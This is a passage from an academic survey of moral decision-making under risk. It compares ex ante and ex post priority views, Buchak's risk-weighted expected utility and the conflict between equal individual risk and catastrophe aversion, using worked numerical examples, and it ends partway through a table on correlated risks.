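A consequentialist who wants to spare the repairman can also change the order of the calculation and keep the outcomes the same. On an ex ante view, she works out how good an act's prospect is for each person, before anyone knows how things will turn out, and then combines these values across people. On an ex post view, she values the distribution of harms and benefits in each possible outcome and then takes the expected value across outcomes. The order makes no difference to a plain utilitarian, but it matters to someone who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off.

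### Two orders of calculation

Let uᵢⱼ be the welfare of person i in state j, where a state is one way things may turn out, and let pⱼ be the probability of that state. With n people, the two calculations are:

Ex ante: (1/n) × Σᵢ (Σⱼ pⱼuᵢⱼ)

Ex post: Σⱼ pⱼ × ((1/n) × Σᵢ uᵢⱼ)

Both formulas add up the same products, so they always agree. Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, gives an example with two people and a prospect called L*:

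| L* | State 1 (probability 0.3) | State 2 (probability 0.7) | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 20 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Average | 11 | 2.5 | 5.05 |

The ex ante calculation averages 6.7 and 3.4, while the ex post calculation is 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 2.5. Both give 5.05. The alternative L# gives each person 5 for certain, so a utilitarian prefers L*. Bovens thinks a social planner could reasonably choose L# out of concern for the poorly off. The planner can weigh the inequality that L* produces in each state, on an ex post view, or the gap between the two people's expectations, on an ex ante view.

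To give priority to the worse off, we apply a function f that rises more slowly as welfare increases, such as the square root. An ex ante priority view applies f to each person's expected welfare, and an ex post priority view applies it to the welfare each person ends up with:

Ex ante priority: (1/n) × Σᵢ f(Σⱼ pⱼuᵢⱼ)

Ex post priority: Σⱼ pⱼ × ((1/n) × Σᵢ f(uᵢⱼ))

With the square root, L* scores about 2.22 ex ante and 1.93 ex post. L# scores √5, or about 2.24, on both views, so it now ranks higher on both. If L# instead gave each person a certain 4.5, it would score 2.12, so L* would again rank higher ex ante, but L# would still rank higher ex post. The rankings would differ because, on the ex ante view, person 1's chance of 20 makes up for her chance of 1 before f is applied, whereas on the ex post view, getting 1 counts as a bad result whatever else might have happened to her.

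### The repairman's chance of survival

Suppose that only survival is at stake, that living counts as 1 and dying as 0, and that people who are not exposed will certainly live. Each person's expected welfare is then her chance of survival, s. An ex post priority view gives the repairman no extra weight here, because everyone ends up with either 1 or 0. All survivors get one score from f and all victims get another, so only the expected number of deaths matters.

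An ex ante priority view can help him, because it applies f to each person's chances. The table shows how far each option's total score falls below the total if everyone were sure to live, so smaller numbers are better.

| | One person with a 0.9 risk | 100 people with a 0.01 risk each | 10,000 people with a 0.001 risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.9 | 1 | 10 |
| Loss with f(s) = √s | 0.68 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
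| Loss with f(s) = −1/s² | 99 | 2.0 | 20 |

If we score each person's survival chance by its square root, the repairman's score falls from 1 to √0.1, or about 0.32, a loss of 0.68. Each of the hundred loses only 0.005, a total of 0.50, so sparing him is better in the close case. In the gas leak, the others' losses total 5.0, so sending him in is still better. If we instead use minus one over the square of the survival chance, his score falls from −1 to −100, and sparing him is better in both cases.

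That second function gives enormous weight to people close to certain death. Sparing someone from a 0.9 risk matters as much as preventing about 50 expected deaths spread thinly over a large population, and sparing someone from a 0.99 risk matters as much as preventing about 5,000. Certain death has an infinitely bad score, so on this view it is better to expose a million people to a 99 percent risk of death than to let one person face certain death.

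The earlier formula for exposure, *p* + *k* × *p*², is milder. With a large enough *k*, it also favors sparing the repairman, and its rankings stay the same if we read it as a priority function over survival chances. On this reading, if he walks out unhurt, his prospect was bad but his outcome was fine, so nobody has to claim that he suffered something terrible.

But prospects change as events unfold, so an ex ante view must specify when to assess them. Suppose the managers have ten repairmen and draw lots. Before the draw, each faces a 0.09 risk, and with −1/s² the total loss is about 2.1, much less than the loss of 20 from releasing the gas. After the draw, one man faces a 0.9 risk, the loss is 99, and the managers should call the plan off. A similar objection to ex ante egalitarians is that they should keep tossing new coins for the same prize, since each toss destroys the equality of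 chances. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2010), the economist Marc Fleurbaey reports Epstein and Segal's answer that one toss is enough if we calculate expectations only at the relevant time and let later decisions depend on what has already happened.

People disagree about when to assess prospects. Bovens describes a survey by Ubel and colleagues (1996) about two tests for colon cancer. A cheap test for everyone would prevent 1,000 deaths, and an expensive test for a randomly chosen half of the population would prevent 1,100. Prospective jurors and medical ethicists were more inclined to favour the cheap test, while experts in decision-making were more inclined to favour the expensive one. Before the random draw, the expensive test gives everyone a better prospect, but afterwards half the population has no test. Bovens suggests that some of the experts may care about equal prospects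 as much as the jurors do, but assess them before the draw.

### Deciding as if we knew

An ex ante priority view satisfies ex ante Pareto because f always rises with expected welfare. But it violates expected utility theory for social preferences, as Diamond's preference for tossing a coin does. An ex post priority view satisfies expected utility theory for social preferences but violates ex ante Pareto. Harsanyi's theorem implies that anyone who wants to give the worse off extra weight must reject one of these two principles.

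Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that ex ante Pareto should be rejected. They imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine will leave both considerably impaired, with a utility of 0.8 each. A second will give one child perfect sight, with a utility of 1, and leave the other severely impaired, at 0.65, with each child equally likely to get either result. Each child's expected utility is 0.8 with the first medicine and 0.825 with the second, so ex ante Pareto favours the second.

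Teresa gives some priority to the worse off. If she knew that Bill would be left with 0.65, she would choose 0.8 for both, and the same goes for Adam. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she should therefore choose 0.8 for both now. Their principle is that if we know we would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, we should already rank them that way. Teresa couldn't justify the risky medicine to Bill by saying that it was in his interest as far as she knew, because she already knows that she would reject it with full information.

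This principle is weaker than expected utility for society, so rejecting expected utility is not enough to defend the ex ante priority view against the argument. With f(x) = −1/x², the view favors the risky medicine before the uncertainty is resolved, but would reject the same result if we knew which child would lose. The principle also counts against sparing the repairman when exactly one of the hundred would die in his place, since exposing him never kills more people than exposing the hundred.

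Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for an objection based on fairness. If Teresa counts each child's equal chance of perfect sight as part of the outcome, she might prefer the risky medicine in both states, and under their principle she should then choose it. Their argument also doesn't apply to choices that affect only one person, or in which everyone shares the same fate, because someone with full information would then prefer one option in some states and the other in the rest.

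Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply the argument more tentatively to a 2009 decision by the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force. The Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits. But routine screening would have prevented some early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a woman's doctor, acting as her agent, should not recommend an option that worsens her prospects. They think public officials also have a duty to distribute health fairly, so a slightly better prospect for each woman should not be enough for officials to recommend against screening.

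Critics may say that Teresa should respect what Adam and Bill want for themselves, at least if they are adults. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that deferring to poorly informed preferences promotes anyone's autonomy. They add that autonomy covers only choices a person has a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa. This second reply works less well for imposed risks, where the exposed person's own body is at stake.

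Bovens replies with a different case that has the same numbers. A lenient alcohol policy lets most people enjoy cheap drinks while a few become alcoholics, and a strict policy prevents the alcoholism but makes everyone slightly worse off. He is more willing to follow ex ante Pareto and choose the lenient policy here than in the breast cancer case, because drinkers usually have some responsibility for what happens to them. If he is right, the correct decision can depend on how the risks arise, even when two cases offer everyone the same prospects and lead to the same distributions.

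Fleurbaey and Zuber look for a compromise that applies ex ante Pareto only when everyone would be equally well off in each state. They replace each unequal distribution with an equal one that is just as good, and then value the resulting prospect. With the square root, state 1 of L* is as good as 8.66 for each person and state 2 is as good as 2.25. If people are neutral towards risks to their welfare, L* is then worth 0.3 × 8.66 + 0.7 × 2.25, or about 4.17 each. However, they find that if Pareto also applies to comparisons between these equal prospects and riskless outcomes, and society's ranking of prospects still follows expected utility, then the ranking of definite outcomes must depend either on people's attitudes to risk or only on the welfare of whoever is worst off.

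### The same person under two names

Ex ante views assume that each person has one prospect. Mahtani challenges this in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*. In her example, a doctor has one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. Either patient would get 10 units of welfare from a full dose, 4 from half a dose and 0 from no dose. The doctor knows that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones is running late, but not which of them is Alice.

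If she treats whoever arrives first, Alice and Belinda each have an expected welfare of 5, which is better than the 4 they would get from half a dose. But Ms Smith has an expected welfare of 10 and Ms Jones has 0. So for the same two patients, treating the first to arrive is better for both if they are identified by first name, but worse for one if they are identified by surname.

Mahtani argues that picking one set of names as the correct one would be a moral choice, which ex ante Pareto was supposed to avoid. She considers counting an option as better for everyone if it is better under at least one set of descriptions, but finds that this amounts to a version of utilitarianism. She prefers to require that the option be better under every set. Teresa can describe Adam and Bill as "the child who would keep perfect sight" and "the other child", and the risky medicine is clearly worse for the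 other child. Under this requirement, ex ante Pareto no longer recommends the risky medicine and so no longer conflicts with Teresa's concern for the worse off.

An ex ante priority view faces the same difficulty, which is harder to solve here because the view requires a number for each person. In the gas leak, every neighbour has a 0.999 chance of survival when identified by name. When identified as "the neighbour most sensitive to the fumes", a person may have a much lower chance, and a function that gives great weight to low chances could then favour sending in the repairman after all.

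### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The calculations so far have used a single set of probabilities, but people in public disputes about risk rarely agree on one. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. For each man, winning has a utility of 1, not fighting 0 and dying −5. If each is 90 percent sure that he will win, his expected utility from fighting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, so both prefer to fight. Ex ante Pareto, applied to each man's own beliefs, then ranks the duel above no duel. But one of them will die, and their utilities will sum to −4 whoever wins.

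Mongin (2016) calls this spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end a way of life they think backward, while the rest expect it to add a little convenience without changing that way of life, which they love. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge, since their reasons conflict, though it gives no reason against building it either.

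Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respond by applying the Pareto condition only where everyone agrees on the probabilities. They prove that society's utilities must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities a weighted average of individual probabilities. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) allow people to disagree, but require that some shared belief could justify everyone's preference. The duel fails this test because each man needs more than a five in six chance of winning, and no shared belief can give both men that.

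People may agree on a probability only because each lacks information that another has, a problem that Pivato and Tchouante (2024) discuss under the name complementary ignorance in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. Suppose a leak is equally likely to be in any of three pipes, and will cause an explosion only if it is in the middle one. Ann has checked the first pipe and Bob the third, and neither found a leak. Each puts the chance of an explosion at one half, but their combined information makes it certain. Under a Pareto condition that applies whenever probabilities match, society would have to endorse any gamble they both accept at even odds. Pivato and Tchouante therefore treat the choice of probabilities as a question about evidence, separate from the ethical question of how to weigh people's utilities.

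McCarthy observes that following people's own beliefs can still be tempting for anyone who sees ethics as a search for fair compromise between people with different beliefs and aims. On that view, a unanimous choice deserves respect even when some of the beliefs behind it are irrational.

### A good prospect without consent

Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act, similarly disagree about how strong a person's complaint against a risk is. They usually compare complaints one at a time without adding them up. On the ex ante version, which Johann Frick has defended, a complaint weakens as the probability of harm falls. The repairman's complaint about a 0.9 risk then outweighs any neighbour's, however many neighbours there are. On the ex post version, which T. M. Scanlon adopted in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), a complaint is as strong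 as the harm itself. If the neighbours' risks are independent, releasing the gas will almost certainly kill somebody, whose complaint is as strong as the repairman's would be. But people killed in road accidents would then have a complaint against driving that nobody's convenience could outweigh, so ordinary activities would again be ruled out. The ex ante version permits driving when it improves everyone's prospects, but it would also allow Huemer's soldier to destroy a random city rather than shoot one man.

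Ex ante views meet part of Hansson's complaint about the Swedish factory. They take account of who bears the risk, and if the neighbours have worse prospects than other people, a priority view gives their losses more weight. But if the neighbours receive benefits that outweigh the risk, these views imply that nothing is wrong. Suppose the factory owner pipes spare heat into the house of the man next door, and the warmth is worth as much to him as removing a 0.02 risk of death. Her fumes expose him to a 0.01 risk, so his prospects improve, and ex ante Pareto ranks the arrangement as better as long as nobody else's prospects are worse. Yet he may have refused both the fumes and the heat. Hansson's rule might also let her go ahead, but she would be overriding the man's right and could still owe him something for it.

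Intentions make no difference, whatever function f we choose. Aiming a brick at the man below counts the same as throwing one without looking if both leave him the same chance of survival.

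## Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

A consequentialist can give extra weight to an act's worse possible outcomes, rather than to people who do badly, as a priority view does. The philosopher Lara Buchak defended one such rule, risk-weighted expected utility, in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). It keeps the utilities and probabilities of expected utility theory and adds a third element, which reflects how willing someone is to risk a bad result for the chance of a good one.

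### Adding up from the worst outcome

To value an option, we order its possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. We start from u₁, since the option can do no worse than that. We then add each improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

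If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility, added up in a different order. Buchak requires that r(0) = 0, that r(1) = 1 and that r never falls as the probability rises. She thinks people can rationally use different functions r that meet these conditions.

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) gives the example of someone who could leave a dull but secure job for a risky start-up. The table uses r(p) = p².

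| How the start-up does | Utility | Chance of at least this much | Weight (p²) | Improvement × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Moderately well | 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 3 × 0.64 = 1.92 |
| Very well | 6 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 |
| Amazingly well | 7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 × 0.0001 = 0.0001 |

The last column adds up to about 3.1. If the secure job has a utility of 4, this person should keep it, although the start-up has a slightly higher expected utility of 4.01. Someone bolder, with r(p) = √p, would value the start-up at 4.88 and take the risk.

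A function such as p² makes a person risk-avoidant because it discounts improvements more heavily the less likely they are. In the extreme case, r is 0 for every probability below 1, so only the worst outcome counts and the rule becomes maximin. Buchak thinks such extremes can be coherent without being reasonable. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident is consistent, but she gives too little weight to everything else that might happen. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is close to the reasonable limit. With p², the ratio is three to one.

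### The Allais choices

The best-known evidence that people weigh outcomes this way comes from a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, people choose between options A and B, then between options C and D.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
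| C | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D. Whatever utilities we assign to the prizes, these choices can't both maximise expected utility, because together they violate the sure-thing principle. Tickets 1–89 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Anyone who prefers B to A should therefore prefer D to C.

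Risk-weighted expected utility allows both common choices. Suppose nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 2. With r(p) = p², A scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, while B scores 1. C scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, while D scores 0.11² = 0.0121. Raising the chance of winning something from 99 to 100 percent adds 0.0199 to the weight on winning, but raising it from 10 to 11 percent adds only 0.0021. Buchak thinks it can be rational to care more about turning a near-certainty into a certainty, so she drops the sure-thing principle.

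Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, doubt that Buchak's theory explains these choices. B guarantees money but not a good life, since a millionaire can still fall seriously ill. Once each prize is treated as leading to a range of possible lives, they argue, the theory fits the common choices only if money almost completely determines how well a life goes. Buchak has offered two replies, and they reject both. Their objection weakens the theory's support from ordinary behaviour, but Buchak also argues for it more directly. She says that utilities and probabilities alone don't determine how to combine them, and she sees no special reason to choose a probability-weighted average.

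### One death, fifty deaths and the repairman

A rule that emphasises the worst outcome might be expected to favour Hansson's 1 in 1,000 chance of one death over his 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty. If each death counts as −1 and r(p) = p², the scores are:

One death: −1 + 0.999² × 1 ≈ −0.002

Fifty deaths: −50 + 0.99999² × 50 ≈ −0.001

The chance of fifty deaths still ranks as better. Expected value gives −0.001 and −0.0005, so the new rule has doubled both numbers. For a small risk q, the weight on the bad outcome is 1 − (1 − q)², which is almost exactly 2q. A different smooth function would have a different multiplier, but it would be about the same for all small risks.

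To reverse the ranking, r has to become extremely steep as the probability approaches 1. With r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), a risk q of the bad outcome gets a weight of √q. The chance of one death then scores about −0.03 and the chance of fifty deaths about −0.16, so the rule ranks the chance of fifty deaths as worse. But the same rule leads to excessive caution in everyday life, because a drive to the pharmacy with a one in 10 million chance of killing somebody is weighted as if the chance were about one in 3,200.

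In the gas leak, we can apply p² to the total number of deaths. Sending the repairman in scores −1 + 0.1² = −0.99. Releasing the gas scores about −11.8 if the neighbours' risks are independent, and about −20 if they will all live or all die together. These two cases score differently despite having the same expected number of deaths, but sending the repairman in scores better than either. If the risks are independent, this is true for any choice of r, because sending him in gives a better chance of keeping deaths below any given number. His complaint is about how much of the risk falls on one person, which a calculation based on total deaths leaves out.

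### From one person's risks to everyone's shares

Buchak's theory can take account of who does badly if we apply its formula to people instead of possible outcomes. Suppose one policy leaves 20 percent of the population with a utility of 1, 50 percent with 4, 29 percent with 6 and 1 percent with 7, while another gives everyone 4. Someone behind a veil of ignorance, who doesn't know which member of society she will be, faces the same choice as the person considering the start-up. Harsanyi would have her maximise expected utility and choose the unequal policy, which averages 4.01 against 4. With the risk function p², the unequal policy is worth only 3.1 to her, so she chooses the equal one.

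This reasoning leads to rank-weighted utilitarianism. We rank people from worst off to best off and use Buchak's formula with shares of the population in place of probabilities. With two people, using p² as the weighting function gives the worse-off person's welfare three times the weight of the other's. In *Relative Priority*, Buchak denies that inequality is bad in itself. She holds that a person's good matters more because they are worse off than others, whereas on an ordinary priority view it matters more because their own welfare is low.

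People have different attitudes to risk, so Buchak must also say which one to use behind the veil. She imagines an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. People might reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks we should choose ice for someone whose preferences we don't know, because if heat left him in intense pain, the chance of great relief would be a poor excuse. Under her Risk Principle, we use another person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. Behind the veil, everyone uses that cautious attitude.

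This could explain why people seem to tolerate more risk in their own lives than inequality between lives. In an experiment by Eric Nord that Buchak cites, participants gave the health of the worst off about five times as much weight as that of the best off, but most were much less cautious about their own health risks. On Buchak's account, individuals may take as much risk as they like for themselves, but a society has to start from the most cautious reasonable attitude.

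Rank weights can help the repairman if we apply them to each person's chance of survival. Suppose either he faces a 0.9 risk or a hundred others each face a 0.01 risk, and these 101 people are the whole population. With p², sending him in scores 0.1 + (100/101)² × 0.9, or about 0.982, while sparing him scores about 0.990. But if we add 899 people who are safe either way, the scores become 0.9982 and 0.9981, and he has to go in. Adding them puts the hundred others near the bottom of the population too, so their risks get almost as much weight as his. It is hard to see why people whom neither option affects should decide whether he goes. If we also risk-weight each person's own chance of survival, he has to go in even without the 899, because this second weighting roughly doubles the small risks but raises his only from 0.9 to 0.99.

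### Risk on both sides of the veil

Buchak's argument from the veil compares only definite distributions, leaving aside policies with uncertain results. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, asks what happens when we include them. The table shows four options for two people, Cat and Dan, in two equally likely states of the world. Nebel uses the weights given by p² for both people and outcomes.

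| Option | Cat and Dan in state 1 | Cat and Dan in state 2 | Rank-weighted value of each state | Risk-weighted value for Cat and Dan | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 20, 20 | 50, 10 | 20, 20 | 27.5, 12.5 | 17.5 |
| X | 20, 15 | 60, 20 | 16.25, 30 | 30, 16.25 | 20.3 |
| Y | 10, 20 | 50, 20 | 12.5, 27.5 | 20, 20 | 17.5 |
| Z | 46, 10 | 10, 46 | 19, 19 | 19, 19 | 19 |

Someone behind the veil knows neither who she is nor which state she is in, so she faces four equally likely possibilities. She ranks Z above W, although W is certain to produce a better distribution, worth 20 instead of 19. She also ranks Z above Y, although Y is better for both Cat and Dan. She does this because she considers only the four numbers and ignores which of them belong to the same person or state.

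Each two-step method solves only one of these problems. If we rank-weight the distribution in each state and then risk-weight the results, W scores 20 and X about 19.7, so we choose W although both people would do better to choose X. If we risk-weight each person's prospects and then rank-weight those, Y scores 20 and X about 19.7, so we choose Y although X gives a better distribution in both states. Nebel imagines that we could learn the state by turning over a napkin. We would choose X whatever we learned, so the second method implies that it is better not to look.

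Nebel doesn't think this refutes Buchak's theory of individual choice or rank-weighted utilitarianism, but he thinks it undermines her argument from the first to the second. Harsanyi's critics usually give up either ex ante Pareto or expected utility for society. The veil method can violate ex ante Pareto and also recommend an option that is worse in every state, which Buchak's own theory forbids an individual to choose. She also says that policies should be justifiable to each person, so it is awkward for her to recommend one when everyone prefers another. She could reply that her argument was only about definite distributions, but that would leave open how to value a prospect for a whole society, which is what Hansson asked.

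### Who knows the odds behind the veil

*Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) challenges a different assumption, that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. To use that assumption in a calculation, they need to know how many people would be in each social class under every principle they consider. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this. Under average utilitarianism, for instance, class sizes would depend on which wages attracted people to necessary jobs, which would in turn depend on how different people value work, leisure and their neighbours' incomes.

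Buchak had anticipated this objection in a 2023 article. She imagined discovering a law of human behaviour by which a certain type of society always had 60 percent of its people in the upper class. She saw no reason for the veil to hide this law, since knowing it would not tempt people to favour themselves. Weithman replies that the veil has purposes besides impartiality. Class sizes depend on a society's culture, technology and balance of power, some of which may be unjust. If people choose their most basic principles of justice while taking those facts for granted, they cannot use the principles to criticise the facts.

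This is a serious objection to Buchak's method as a rival to Rawls's theory of a society's basic institutions. It has much less force against using the method for particular risks, since a regulator considering a factory needs to know how many people live next to it. Weithman allows that the method may suit questions such as how to distribute scarce medical resources.

Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, shows that the rule people choose behind the veil depends heavily on what they know. He assumes that they are unsure of their chances of being in each position, and that they dislike this uncertainty as well as ordinary risk. They then choose an egalitarian rule that differs in form from those of Harsanyi, Rawls and Buchak. If small changes in the set-up produce such different theories, we can't use the veil alone to decide which is right.

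### Whose attitude to risk

Even when only one person is at risk, whoever decides on her behalf must choose how cautious to be. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma considers a patient with two possible treatments. One will certainly cost her two years of life, and the other carries a 10 percent chance of losing 18 years. The second has the smaller expected loss, 1.8 years, but with the risk function p² it counts as a loss of 3.42 years, so a cautious patient could prefer the first.

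Buchak thinks a doctor who knows the patient's attitude to risk should defer to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral decision-making applies this idea to a government choosing between cutting air pollution and preventing fatal traffic accidents. Cutting pollution would add six months to the average life, and preventing accidents would add three months. Cleaner air would help everyone about equally, while safer roads would mainly help the few people who would otherwise die in accidents. If the public is cautious enough, deferring to its attitude could require the government to choose safer roads.

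Bovens disagrees, and thinks that when choosing for other people it is reasonable to be more cautious than they would be, even if they are rational and fully informed. Someone who chooses for another feels responsible for the result, and may refuse to let a disaster happen. But Thoma points out that if the decision-maker can choose the attitude to risk, it is unclear why she may be more cautious but not bolder. A meta-analysis that Thoma cites found that people sometimes take fewer risks for others than for themselves and sometimes more, and that their choices for others have little to do with what they predict those others would choose.

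Thoma argues that whether a doctor should defer to a patient's attitude to risk depends on what such an attitude is. If the patient cares about chances for their own sake, as Stefánsson and Bradley allow, a doctor who ignores her attitude deprives her of something she values. But on Buchak's theory, the attitude only determines how she pursues other things, such as more years of life. If the doctor chooses the risky treatment and the patient loses no years, she has everything she wanted. A consequentialist then has little reason to defer to her, although someone who believes in respecting autonomy might still have one.

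Mogensen sharpens the conflict with consequentialism by giving the Allais gambles to two people. Suppose Ann and Bob value money equally and both have the common Allais preferences. We can give A to Ann and D to Bob, or B to Ann and C to Bob. Both prefer the second arrangement. Yet whichever ticket wins, the two arrangements pay out the same sums and differ at most in who gets which. If that difference doesn't matter, the arrangements are equally good in every state. A consequentialist therefore has no reason to choose the one Ann and Bob both prefer, unless she counts their chances as part of the outcome.

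Richard Pettigrew replies that consequentialism determines how good outcomes are but not which attitude to risk to use in pursuing them, so we can let the people affected influence that attitude and then apply it to total welfare. Mogensen answers that this would still permit the arrangement that neither Ann nor Bob wants. He adds that a duty to give people such influence must come from respect for them, since it doesn't come from the value of outcomes.

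Pettigrew's method can also rank human extinction above survival. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, while survival has a 0.6 chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 0.4 chance of one worth −100. Survival has an expected value of 20, but with p² it scores −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28. Pettigrew reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, and took it as a reason to distrust attempts to set priorities by combining a theory of total welfare with a theory of choice. Mogensen objects that respecting people's attitudes to risk requires applying the risk weighting to each person's own prospects before adding them up. Someone who will exist only if humanity survives has no level of welfare if it goes extinct, so she has no risk-weighted expected welfare to add.

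## Equal individual risk against avoiding large disasters

Two of Hansson's objections to expected value can conflict, although both seem to be arguments for the same kind of caution. He thought a rational person might refuse to expose one repairman to near-certain death, even if refusing meant more expected deaths, and might also take special care to avoid disasters. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that, on certain assumptions, a preference for sharing risks equally conflicts with a preference for avoiding disasters.

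### Keeney's result

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Keeney defined risk equity as a preference for spreading a given total of risk evenly over individuals. He defined catastrophe aversion as a preference for avoiding many deaths at once when the expected number of deaths is the same.

Suppose one option exposes Ann to a 0.2 risk of death and Bob to none, while another exposes each of them to a 0.1 risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way. Under the first option, there is a 0.80 chance that nobody dies and a 0.20 chance that Ann does. Under the second, if the risks are independent, the chance that both die is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the chance that neither dies is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which leaves a 0.18 chance of exactly one death. Sharing the risk therefore widens the spread of possible death tolls, because it makes it possible that both die and slightly more likely that both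 survive.

Now suppose that the value of an outcome depends only on how many people die. No deaths count as 0, one death as −1 and two deaths as −*b*. The uneven option then has an expected value of −0.2, and the even option has an expected value of −0.18 − 0.01*b*. The even option is better only if *b* is less than 2, so anyone who prefers it must think that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. Someone averse to catastrophes thinks that two deaths are more than twice as bad. If she sets *b* at 3, the even option scores −0.21, so she will leave the whole risk with Ann.

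Other numbers give the same result. Moving risk δ from a person with risk p₁ to a person with a smaller risk p₂ raises the chance that both die by δ × (p₁ − p₂ − δ), which is positive as long as the second person doesn't end up with the larger risk. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) proves a similar result for any number of people with independent risks.

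The conflict also affects Hansson's choice between a 0.9 risk for one repairman and a 0.01 risk for each of a hundred others. If the repairman goes in, at most one person dies. If the others face independent risks, there is about a 26 percent chance that at least two of them die. Anyone who especially wants to avoid multiple deaths therefore has an extra reason to send him in.

### Counting more than the number of deaths

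A rule based only on death tolls cannot account for Ann's complaint that she bears all the risk. It can favour the option that spreads risk evenly only by treating a second death as less bad than the first, which is not what people who care about fairness have in mind.

Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, give an example in which such a rule overlooks fairness. A country has two cities of 50 people each, and a hurricane may destroy one or the other. Without protection, each city has a 0.1 chance of destruction. If the government spends its whole emergency budget on one city, the people there are safe and those in the other city still face a 0.1 risk. If it divides the budget, everyone faces a 0.05 risk. Either way, there is a 0.1 chance that exactly 50 people die and a 0.9 chance that nobody does. A rule based on death tolls must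 therefore rank the two options equally, although dividing the budget is fairer and makes no disaster more likely.

One remedy is to count individual risks separately. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish equity in people's risks beforehand from equity in the eventual deaths, and several writers have combined a measure of each. A planner who sets *b* at 3 could then still divide the risk between Ann and Bob, if she thinks leaving it all with Ann is bad enough to outweigh the difference of 0.01. She no longer contradicts herself, but must decide how much extra risk of both dying to accept for the sake of equality. An ex ante priority view, which gives priority to people with poor prospects, doesn't settle this because it is neutral about how many people die together.

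In *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk* (1991), Fishburn and Sarin consider how deaths fall across groups, such as families or neighbourhoods. They assign a probability to each set of people who might die, so four deaths in one family can count differently from one death in each of four families.

Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli also consider who dies with whom. In their example, five factory workers work different shifts, and each shift has a 1 in 8 chance of an accident that kills everyone present. One rota gives a single worker a 1 in 4 chance of dying alone, while another gives two workers a 1 in 8 chance each. Each worker's total risk and the chance of each death toll are the same under both rotas. Someone who thinks death is easier to face with others could still prefer one rota to the other.

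### When the same event threatens everyone

Keeney's assumption of independence is often false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. But a single fire could destroy them all, or a maintenance worker could make the same mistake on each.

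Bernard and her co-authors give a formula for two people that includes the correlation ρ between their risks, which is 0 if the risks are independent. When Ann and Bob each have a 0.1 risk of dying, the chance that both die is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The table compares leaving all the risk to Ann with three ways of sharing it.

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has a 0.2 risk, Bob none | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
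| 0.1 each, independent | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 each, from a shared shock | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 each, but never both | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

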